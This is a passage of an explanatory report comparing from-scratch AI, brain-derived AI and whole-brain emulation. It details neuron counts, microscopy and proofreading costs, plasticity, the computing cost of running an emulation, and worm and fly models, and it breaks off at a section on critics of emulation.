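# Copying the brain, reverse-engineering it or building AI from scratch: strategic trade-offs and the limits of non-invasive neural interfaces

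## What are the three routes to human-level machine intelligence?

Human-level machine intelligence is a computer system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used roughly that definition in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014. Since the 2000s, researchers have compared three ways of building such a system. Engineers design and train from-scratch AI without copying a brain. This category includes today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Brain-derived AI would use general principles learned from studying brains. Whole-brain emulation would copy one person's brain into software and run the copy.

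The order in which the three routes succeed may matter, because the resulting machines could differ in safety and because work on one route can help another succeed sooner. The routes also differ in how much researchers must already know about the brain, and therefore in what they must measure.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own signal when those it receives add up past a threshold. For most neurons, the outgoing signal is a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

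Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, junctions with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a lay companion to that survey, puts the resolution needed to trace the wiring at 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction. A connectome is a complete wiring diagram, showing every neuron and which others it connects to. Connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use, and the plasticity rules that govern these changes are the basis of learning and memory.

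The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, which a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, also gives. Both are less certain than they look. The neuron count comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reworked that study's statistics. With four brains, a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and supports an average of only 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

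Synapse counts are less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex (the folded outer layer) alone, and 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion, so 170 trillion is probably low. A twofold error would change the size of the computer an emulation needs but would hardly change the comparison between the routes.

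### What each route takes from the brain

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) gives the clearest statement of the three-way split. Daniel Eth, then in applied physics at Yale, sorted the routes by how closely they resemble a human brain and asked which technologies each would need.

From-scratch AI takes nothing from the brain. It needs computing hardware and AI research, which Eth judged to be both necessary and sufficient if advanced enough. Faster hardware lets researchers test algorithms more quickly, and better algorithms help to design faster hardware. Language models, for example, require little neuroscience. A model starts with random parameters and predicts the next word of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters whenever the prediction is wrong.

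Language models are neural networks, a name and idea that came from biology. Bostrom, writing in The Conversation, listed the neural network and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) among the things people already knew about how the brain works. Strictly speaking, then, much of modern AI derives partly from ideas about the brain. But language models still count as built from scratch, because Schons is right that artificial networks have very little in common with brain tissue, and nobody has to examine a brain to train a new one.

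Brain-derived AI takes general principles from the brain. It needs hardware and conceptual neuroscience, meaning an account of what the brain's circuits compute that is good enough for a programmer to reuse. The account can be incomplete because, as Eth pointed out, engineers can fill the gaps with their own algorithms that do the same job differently.

Whole-brain emulation copies everything that matters from one brain. In Bostrom's outline in The Conversation, technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through an array of microscopes. Software traces the connections from the images. Programmers then combine this map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the combined model on a very large computer. He thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

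In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished knowing how a piece of cortex is put together and how its parts respond to signals from knowing why it is organised that way or what it is for. They hypothesised that an emulation needs the parts, the connections and the local rules that determine how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next. Intelligence would then emerge from the running model whether or not its builders understood it. They acknowledged that researchers would still need some theory to tell relevant data from irrelevant data and to check whether the model worked.

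Emulation and brain-derived AI are therefore near opposites in the understanding they require, although they draw on the same science. Eth also expected emulation to need more hardware, because it has to reproduce details that a looser design can skip. He added another technology, nanoscale neural probes, which Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed to do without. Nobody has yet built these sensors, which would be small enough to record activity inside the cells of a living brain, in very large numbers.

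| Route | What it takes from the brain | Technologies that Eth lists |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch AI | Nothing | Hardware; AI research |
| Brain-derived AI | General principles | Hardware; neuroscience, mainly concepts |
| Whole-brain emulation | One brain in full | More hardware; neuroscience, mainly details; nanoscale neural probes |

Some projects do not fit a single row. Eth noted that a model of a generic human brain, with typical wiring and no particular person's memories, falls between brain-derived AI and whole-brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom called the successful version a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation would have to resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills.

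A model from Fudan University in China falls in the wide middle ground between the routes. According to Schons, Jianfeng Feng's team simulated 86 billion neurons and used an MRI scan of Feng's own head to guide their density and connections. MRI cannot resolve synapses, so the model has as many neurons as a human brain and the broad layout of Feng's, but it does not reproduce the specific connections between his neurons.

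### Simulation and emulation

In this field, simulating a brain means imitating what it does, while emulating it means reproducing how it does it, although people often use the two words as synonyms.

Sandberg and Bostrom formally defined simulation and emulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the inputs I and the present state, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The brain's outward behaviour is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f once each state of the model has been matched one-to-one with a state of the brain.

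No brain emulation could pass even the weaker test if it were applied strictly. A system of three neurons can already be chaotic, so even a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none. A larger model would not remove this limit, because a great many different brains could have written the same pages,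 and the diary holds too little information to tell them apart.

This thought experiment shows what an emulation is for more than it shows that one would work. Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation by how a model is built. They treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against the living brain, so a model with the right kind of internal structure can still predict badly.

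The definition also doesn't specify how detailed the match must be. Both the 2008 and the 2025 texts describe reproducing a brain's causal processes at a chosen level of detail, which could be whole neurons, the chemistry inside them, or single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues define "whole" more precisely, requiring a model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents.

By these standards, Schons classes language models as simulations. The term is exactly right for a model of one diarist but a little loose for a general chatbot, which has learned from millions of writers and so has no single brain to match.

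### Neuromorphic chips are a different matter

Much of the strategic literature, including Bostrom's and Eth's work, uses "neuromorphic AI" to mean what this report calls brain-derived AI. Computer engineers mostly use "neuromorphic" for hardware. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (Schuman, Potok and colleagues, 2017) applies the word to brain-inspired computers, devices and models that depart from standard computer design. Many neuromorphic chips pass spikes between artificial neurons and keep memory and processing in the same place. Engineers are interested in these designs mainly because they hope to match the brain's low energy use.

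A chip of this kind does not commit its owner to any of the three routes, because it can in principle compute anything that an ordinary computer can. *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (Date, Schuman and colleagues, 2021) proves this using artificial neurons with only two settings, a firing threshold and a rate at which stored signal leaks away, and synapses with only a strength and a delay. The proof combines these into circuits for the small set of basic functions and operations that together generate every computable function. It assumes an unlimited supply of neurons and does not guarantee speed.

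In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. They estimated from preliminary measurements that it would generate text almost three times as fast as similar-sized conventional models on a small graphics processor, using about half the energy per word fragment. The model is still from-scratch AI because it learned from text rather than from brain data. Conversely, Feng's human-scale brain model ran on 14,012 ordinary graphics processors.

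Engineers disagree about how closely even the hardware should follow biology. In the debate behind Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*, Bill Dally, a chief scientist at chipmaker NVIDIA, argued that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers, though he thought neuromorphic machines would be useful for simulating biology. The speakers repeatedly compared birds with aeroplanes, which also have two wings but use jet engines, which have no counterpart in nature.

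### How the comparison developed

The modern discussion starts with a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, where the Future of Humanity Institute brought together specialists in brain scanning, computing, neurobiology and nanotechnology. The workshop led to the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom left ethics and social consequences aside and asked only what an emulation would take. One of their reasons for taking the idea seriously, which reads oddly now, was that they thought emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

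Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted the question from feasibility to strategy. He compared the routes and judged brain-derived AI the most dangerous, because people could build it without fully understanding it. He also warned, in The Conversation, that efforts to emulate a brain would probably lead to brain-derived AI before they succeeded. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online series on the book, covers two routes instead of three: developing algorithms by hand and replicating a brain in great detail.

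In a 2017 paper, Eth added the list of technologies and argued, partly against Bostrom, that emulation would be the best of the three to have first. Eth also acknowledged that dividing the field into three was a simplification.

By 2025, some routes had advanced further than others. Language models had, in Schons's judgement, passed humans on many cognitive tasks, while brain emulation remained a small field. According to a survey Zanichelli and colleagues published that year, fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation.

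The survey also shows a change in what researchers think they need. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named three capabilities, which were scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. The 2025 list starts with recording the brain's activity, followed by mapping its structure and running the model. Technicians can map the structure after death, when they can slice the tissue and take as long as they like. Activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive, and in people the skull is in the way. Today's non-invasive interfaces, which work from outside the head without surgery, blur the activity badly. Electrodes on the scalp add together the signals of millions of neurons, and functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds.

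Building AI from scratch doesn't require measuring a brain. For copying the brain or reverse-engineering it, the questions are what researchers must measure and whether they can measure it from outside the brain.

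## What would it take to copy a human brain and run the copy?

Researchers have tried every step of copying a brain, from preserving the tissue to running the model, on small animals or small pieces of tissue, but nobody has yet mapped the whole brain of a mouse.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, estimates the quantities for a human brain. Its author wrote it with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, which also drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations. The author calls the estimates rough, and several need correcting. But many of the inputs come from the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

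### Preserving and cutting the tissue

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after death. To preserve its structure, laboratories pump chemical fixatives through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it, then remove the brain. A person would have to die the same way for their brain to be copied equally well.

Scanning destroys the only original, and the scan may later turn out to have missed something important, such as a protein. The memo therefore recommends scanning and emulating at least one whole mouse brain first.

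Stains and gels spread slowly through tissue, so technicians have to divide a large brain before they can treat it. Laboratories now routinely handle pieces about a millimetre thick, and a human brain would yield 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. For electron microscopy, a diamond knife then cuts sections about 30 nanometres thick. A brain 93 millimetres high would yield about three million sections even if the knife could cut right across it, and the memo's estimate is 30 to 40 million. One torn section interrupts every fibre that passes through it, and an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signal, crosses 50,000 images per millimetre if the images are 20 nanometres apart.

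Expansion microscopy avoids the thinnest cuts by enlarging the tissue. Technicians bind the tissue's proteins to a gel, soften the tissue chemically and add water, which makes the gel swell. Sixteenfold expansion in each direction increases the volume 4,096 times, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about five cubic metres of gel. A cubic millimetre of tissue would become a block 1.6 centimetres on a side, not the 16 centimetres given in one of the memo's appendices, so the laboratory would be much smaller than the appendix suggests. The chemistry takes four or five days per block. According to the memo, preparing a whole brain would take at least several weeks, however many people worked on it.

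### Imaging it

The fastest electron microscopes scan a section with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put each machine's effective rate at 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, allowing for downtime and sample changes. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometres. At the higher rate, one microscope would take about 80 years to scan it, and twenty would take four. In the survey, the twenty-microscope scan is only a projection, although the memo's wording implies that it has already been done.

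A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so the same method would take about 190,000 microscope-years. An independent estimate in the survey, 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade, comes to 300,000 microscope-years, which is close for estimates of this kind.

The memo estimates that this scan would cost around $100 billion, which is probably too low. Each microscope lasts three to five years and costs $0.5 million to $10 million, plus about as much again in maintenance over its life. The scan would take 190,000 microscope-years, and so 38,000 to 63,000 machines, at a total cost of roughly $40 billion to $1.3 trillion. Machines with 91 beams are among the most expensive, so the true cost would be high in that range.

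Expansion microscopy is slower today but uses much cheaper equipment. In the best demonstration so far, a method called LICONN resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth with a standard light microscope. It imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope running all year would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years.

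Most of the delay comes from the optics. LICONN recorded 17 million voxels a second, while a newer design, ExA-SPIM, has reached 946 million, about 56 times as many. Dividing 900,000 microscope-years by 56 gives the memo's figure of 16,000.

| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, current optics | about 370 | 900,000 |
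| Expansion microscopy, optics 56 times as fast | about 7 | 16,000 |

Nobody has built the instrument in the last row. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. The estimate depends on keeping that speed while resolving details a tenth of that size. If engineers manage it, 16,000 microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each would cost $3 billion to $4 billion and could scan a human brain in a year. The memo's plan also needs 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and its estimate leaves out the price of the chemicals. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

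Expansion microscopy can also show which receptor proteins a synapse contains, which modellers need to know to work out what the synapse does. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but not its receptors. In expanded tissue, technicians can label proteins with fluorescent antibodies, four to six at a time and up to about twenty over several rounds. Each round requires imaging the brain again, so labelling twenty proteins would take four or five passes and raise the total from 16,000 microscope-years to between 64,000 and 80,000. The LICONN team has trained software to predict some synaptic proteins from a neuron's structure alone, which could make some of those passes unnecessary.

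Two other methods are much further behind. X-ray imaging at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, has resolved synapses without slicing the tissue, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. Imaging a human brain this way would take millions of years at the present speed. Sequencing methods give each living neuron its own genetic tag and read the connections from the mixed tags, but nobody has used them to map every synapse in a brain.

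The data would be enormous but manageable. A full scan at 10 nanometres would produce one to three zettabytes (10²¹ bytes each), but the wiring diagram extracted from it would take up only about two petabytes (10¹⁵ bytes each), at roughly 100 bits per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that images can be compressed up to 128-fold with neurons still traceable. Streaming the uncompressed images over a year would take about 600 terabits a second, and Google has already demonstrated 13,000 terabits a second inside one data centre.

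### Tracing and proofreading the neurons

Software follows each neuron from one image to the next, but it can split one neuron into several or join two into one. People then have to find and fix these errors. The largest human sample so far is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Software found some 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, and experts then spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. The first release contained 104 corrected cells.

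Proofreading 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, this would cost $3 trillion.

It isn't clear whether 3.5 hours is too high or too low. Most long axons extend beyond a sample that small, so complete neurons should take longer. Correcting just the local branches of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. But about 69 billion of a human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few branches.

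Either way, people cannot do all the proofreading by hand. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), describes two tools that reduce the work. Google Research released the first, PATHFINDER, in 2025. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to recognise normal branching, curvature and proportions. The program generates possible ways to join fragments into neurons and rejects those that look biologically implausible. On one set of high-quality images, it increased proofreading speed 84-fold.

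An 84-fold gain would reduce 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion. Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, which works out at about 7.4 million hours for a mouse brain and 18 billion for a human one. On these figures, a mouse brain becomes feasible, but a human brain would still occupy at least 1.8 million people for a year, so the software has to improve at least another hundredfold.

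E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 different marker proteins, and each neuron produces a random combination of them that serves as its barcode. If every marker is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. Technicians stain for the proteins in several rounds, and software can then match two fragments of a neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres, so a torn section no longer ruins the trace. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with PRISM as with single-colour labelling.

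A human brain would need more markers. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would still have the same barcode as a neuron they synapse with, which is a tolerable error rate. Delivery is a greater problem because the viruses must reach nearly every neuron, and one of the better versions, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so anyone hoping for a barcoded copy would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and the method cannot help with a brain already in storage.

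### Setting the parameters

A wiring diagram does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Modellers describe the response with equations. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage u follows

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

where I is the incoming current, R the cell's electrical resistance, u₀ its resting voltage and τ the time over which the charge leaks away. When u passes a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. More detailed Hodgkin–Huxley models, named after the physiologists who worked out the electrical basis of the spike, track the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. A modeller can also divide a neuron into compartments, so that one branch can respond differently from another.

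More detailed models have more parameters. According to Schons, even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds, and detailed versions often have millions. Modellers usually adjust the values until the model's spikes match recordings from real cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the survey, identifies the shortage of such data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

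More recordings of the same kind would not fully determine a model's parameters, because different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. A model that matches a recording may therefore have the wrong values and fail when conditions change. Experimenters can rule out some sets by stimulating chosen neurons and measuring how others respond, but they cannot do this across a whole human brain.

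Modellers would instead have to infer most of the values from anatomy and chemistry. Some evidence suggests they could. Researchers recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same tissue, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Nobody has shown that anatomy can supply the other values, and it is unclear how far it can replace recordings from living brains. Most current models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. About half of the 500 to 850 peptides that chemists have identified in the mouse brain are neuromodulators, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

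### Why plasticity is the hardest part

A model with fixed connections can process current input but cannot learn or form new memories. According to the memo, such a copy should behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To do a week's work, the copy would also need the plasticity rules.

The brain changes at several speeds. Synapses weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after heavy use, and existing models capture this fairly well. Over minutes to hours, synapses change in lasting ways. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Slower changes involve more of the cell's chemistry, and researchers know less about them.

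Standard models of lasting change in synapses use spike timing. In these models, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule fits many laboratory experiments, but it fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate rules fit better, but it is unknown whether any of these rules holds in a living brain during ordinary activity.

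To learn the rule that governs how synapses change, researchers need to observe the same synapse before and after it changes, along with the signals that reached it in between. The methods that can map every synapse destroy the tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment, and better microscopes would not solve this problem. Researchers can follow neurons in a dish for weeks, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

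The memo proposes to solve this with a huge number of separate experiments. Technicians would grow a neuron of a known type from stem cells, stimulate it in a known way, fix it after a set time and measure its molecules. Repeating this with different neurons, stimuli and delays would gradually reveal the rule. At $30 to $100 each, a million measurements would cost around $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than the optimistic estimate for the scan. The author does not know which number is closer. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature.

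The alternative is to simulate a synapse molecule by molecule. At current prices, each virtual measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, but it would record the entire course of the change rather than only the end. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost, but they can't speed up the growth of the neurons that physical experiments depend on.

The difficulty depends partly on how exact the rules must be. The memo argues that fast signalling tolerates errors, because people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but that the learning rules are easily disrupted. Its evidence is that antidepressants change emotional responses, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. A copy with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original on long-term medication, recognisable but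 different in mood and in how it learns.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. Benzodiazepines act directly on receptors that carry fast inhibitory signals, so their effect on memory is also evidence that small errors in fast signalling matter. Losing some tissue is also different from having every synapse slightly wrong. The evidence supports a broader worry that small chemical errors of either kind could change a person.

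Researchers may need to work out the rules only once, which counts in the project's favour. If people differ mostly in their wiring, which is the memo's assumption, later copies can reuse the rules found for the first emulation. Genetic differences would add some work for each person.

Plasticity also affects what sort of body the copy needs, because a frozen model could not adjust to a different one. A brain model has to receive sensations and send out movements, even if only in a virtual world. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether an ordinary virtual body would do. One side favours rebuilding the original body, since motor skills fit particular limbs and hormones influence mood. The other side argues that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else, so a brain could adjust to a generic body.

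### Budgets and dates

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping every connection in a mouse brain. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower estimate for proofreading, of more than $1 billion.

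Schons now believes that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. The drop from Wellcome's figure is plausible because proofreading made up more than 95% of it. But nobody has used these tools on a whole mouse brain, and proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To map a brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

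Schons estimates that a convincing mouse brain emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic, and they apply only if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

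His cost estimates for a human brain are hard to reconcile. Scaling up from the mouse, he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. That is more than the tens of billions he allows for the complete emulation, so the lower estimate can hold only if equipment becomes much cheaper.

Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains rather than represent a particular person. On the memo's interpretation, his estimate covers only a frozen model. He lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include, but he doesn't estimate the cost of the experiments that would reveal the rules of plasticity. A lasting copy of one chosen person would therefore cost more and take longer than his headline figures suggest.

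### Running the copy

The computing power needed to run the copy depends on how much detail it must include, and nobody knows how much that is. The 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The memo uses an intermediate level of detail from the 2025 survey, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that weaken with repeated use and then recover. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times for each second of simulated brain activity.

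At that rate, each neuron takes 3.45 million operations a second, so 86 billion neurons take 3 × 10¹⁷. Each synapse takes only 80,000, but there are 170 trillion of them, which adds 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Synapses account for 98% of the work. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this type a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 of them.

Most of that computation is unnecessary, because a typical synapse receives only a few spikes a second and nothing happens to it in between. A program can leave the synapse alone until a spike arrives and then calculate its new state in one step of about 100 operations. At one spike a second, the work per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to 100. The neurons still need continuous updating, so the total falls only about 40-fold. With plasticity and the work of passing spikes between chips included, the memo's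 estimate is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 5,000 H100s could do that with less precise arithmetic.

Memory then becomes the limit. The computer must store every synapse's strength, connections and recent history, whether or not the synapse is active. The memo's estimate for this is 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. But the memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, which would hold only 1.6 petabytes.

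An appendix explains the difference. The central case drops many of the weakest synapses to reduce the total to about two petabytes, then rounds down the number of chips.

| Memory | What the program stores | H100 chips | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petabyte | Only the stronger synapses, after heavy pruning | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| 2 petabytes | Most synapses, after moderate pruning | 25,000 | $50,000 |
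| 3 petabytes | All synapses, low estimate | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| 5 petabytes | All synapses, high estimate | 62,500 | $125,000 |

Renting 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, the figure the memo uses in its comparisons. That assumes pruning, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model and which could remove stored information that an emulation is meant to keep. Without pruning, the cost is two to three times as high. Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so 10,400 to 17,400 of them could store all the synapses, although each costs more to rent.

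Synchronizing the chips limits how fast the copy can run. Every chip must finish each simulated 0.1-millisecond step before any can start the next, so a step can take 100 microseconds at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds just to update them. At five times human speed, that leaves about nine microseconds for synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, a step can take only ten microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron updates.

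Five times human speed is therefore an upper limit, and existing systems are far slower. The Fudan University model, with simpler neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes the delay mainly to chips waiting for messages from one another. Newer chips and better software should narrow the gap, but just matching human speed would still require running at least 65 times faster than the Fudan model, with more than three times as many synapses.

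### What an hour of its work would cost

At the memo's rate of $200 an hour for a senior professional, an emulation running at human speed for $40,000 an hour would cost 200 times as much. At five times human speed, each hour of its work would cost $8,000, still 40 times as much. If the program stores every synapse, the emulation would cost 375 to 625 times as much as the professional at human speed.

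AI is cheaper still. At the prices in the memo, a leading language model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation that took several hours over it would cost more than $100,000, millions of times as much. The two are not quite comparable, because a person may spend those hours checking facts or thinking about the problem, and a single draft from a model leaves that work out. It is fairer to compare what the same hardware could run. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

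There would also be few emulations. According to the memo, 1% of the world's computing power could run 20 of them, based on a forecast that the total would equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does, could greatly reduce these figures. AI companies already use it to make cheaper versions of their models. In 2020, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate was that matching the brain's abilities would take 10¹⁵ operations a second, several hundred times less than the memo's figure for an emulation. An H100 can reach about that speed on the dense matrix arithmetic that neural networks use but detailed brain models cannot exploit. If a distilled copy ran at that rate and its memory shrank to match, it might need only a handful of chips and cost a few dollars an hour, less than the human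 professional.

It is doubtful that the smaller network would still be a copy of the person. Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to perform the brain's tasks, and reproducing a particular person's memories and character may well take more. The result also depends on the training data. If engineers can train the network on the spikes passing between brain regions, each second of the emulation supplies a great deal of information, but if they have only the emulation's speech and behaviour, they face the same shortage of information as with the model trained on a diary.

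The memo's guess is that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but it is much less certain that distillation could capture how their beliefs and memories develop over months. To learn that, the smaller network might need examples lasting months or years, and engineers would have to run the full emulation for all that time, at $40,000 an hour or more. A year at human speed would cost about $350 million, and if the emulation is conscious, it would live through that whole year.

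## How well do today's digital copies of small brains work?

Nobody has yet copied a human brain, so the direct evidence on how well copying works comes from small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the fruit fly but only partial recordings of their neural activity. They have recorded activity in most of the young zebrafish's brain but are still mapping its wiring. For mice and people, they have small samples of both. The figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025.

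| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | 70,000 to 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Single cells only in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
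| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | About 100 per probe |

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm a millimetre long. John White's team published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They had to combine sections from several worms, and later maps of individual animals show that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

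Neural activity is harder to record than wiring is to map. Researchers mostly use calcium imaging, in which they engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, then film the glow through a microscope. Nobody has recorded much more than half of the worm's neurons this way. Schons writes that even half is possible only in immobilised worms, and that the figure for freely moving worms is under a third. The second figure looks too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that followed about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each.

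Movement is still the main obstacle. A crawling worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while the body bends into waves, circles and loops. According to Schons, no current algorithm can follow all these shapes, so the software loses track of which glowing dot is which neuron.

BAAIWorm, released in 2024, models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel. The developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until activity in the simulated neurons rose and fell together much as it does in real ones. The network drives a soft virtual body with 96 muscles, which zigzags through simulated fluid towards a chemical it can sense.

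When the developers removed the synapses, the simulated worm could no longer move forward properly, so the network does contribute to the crawling. But the model doesn't learn, sleep or search for mates, as real worms do. Its synapse values were fitted to the recordings rather than measured, and other values might fit equally well.

### Forty years without a digital worm

Critics of emulation often argue that if a complete wiring diagram of the worm's 300 neurons has not led to a working digital worm in 40 years, there is little hope of emulating the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

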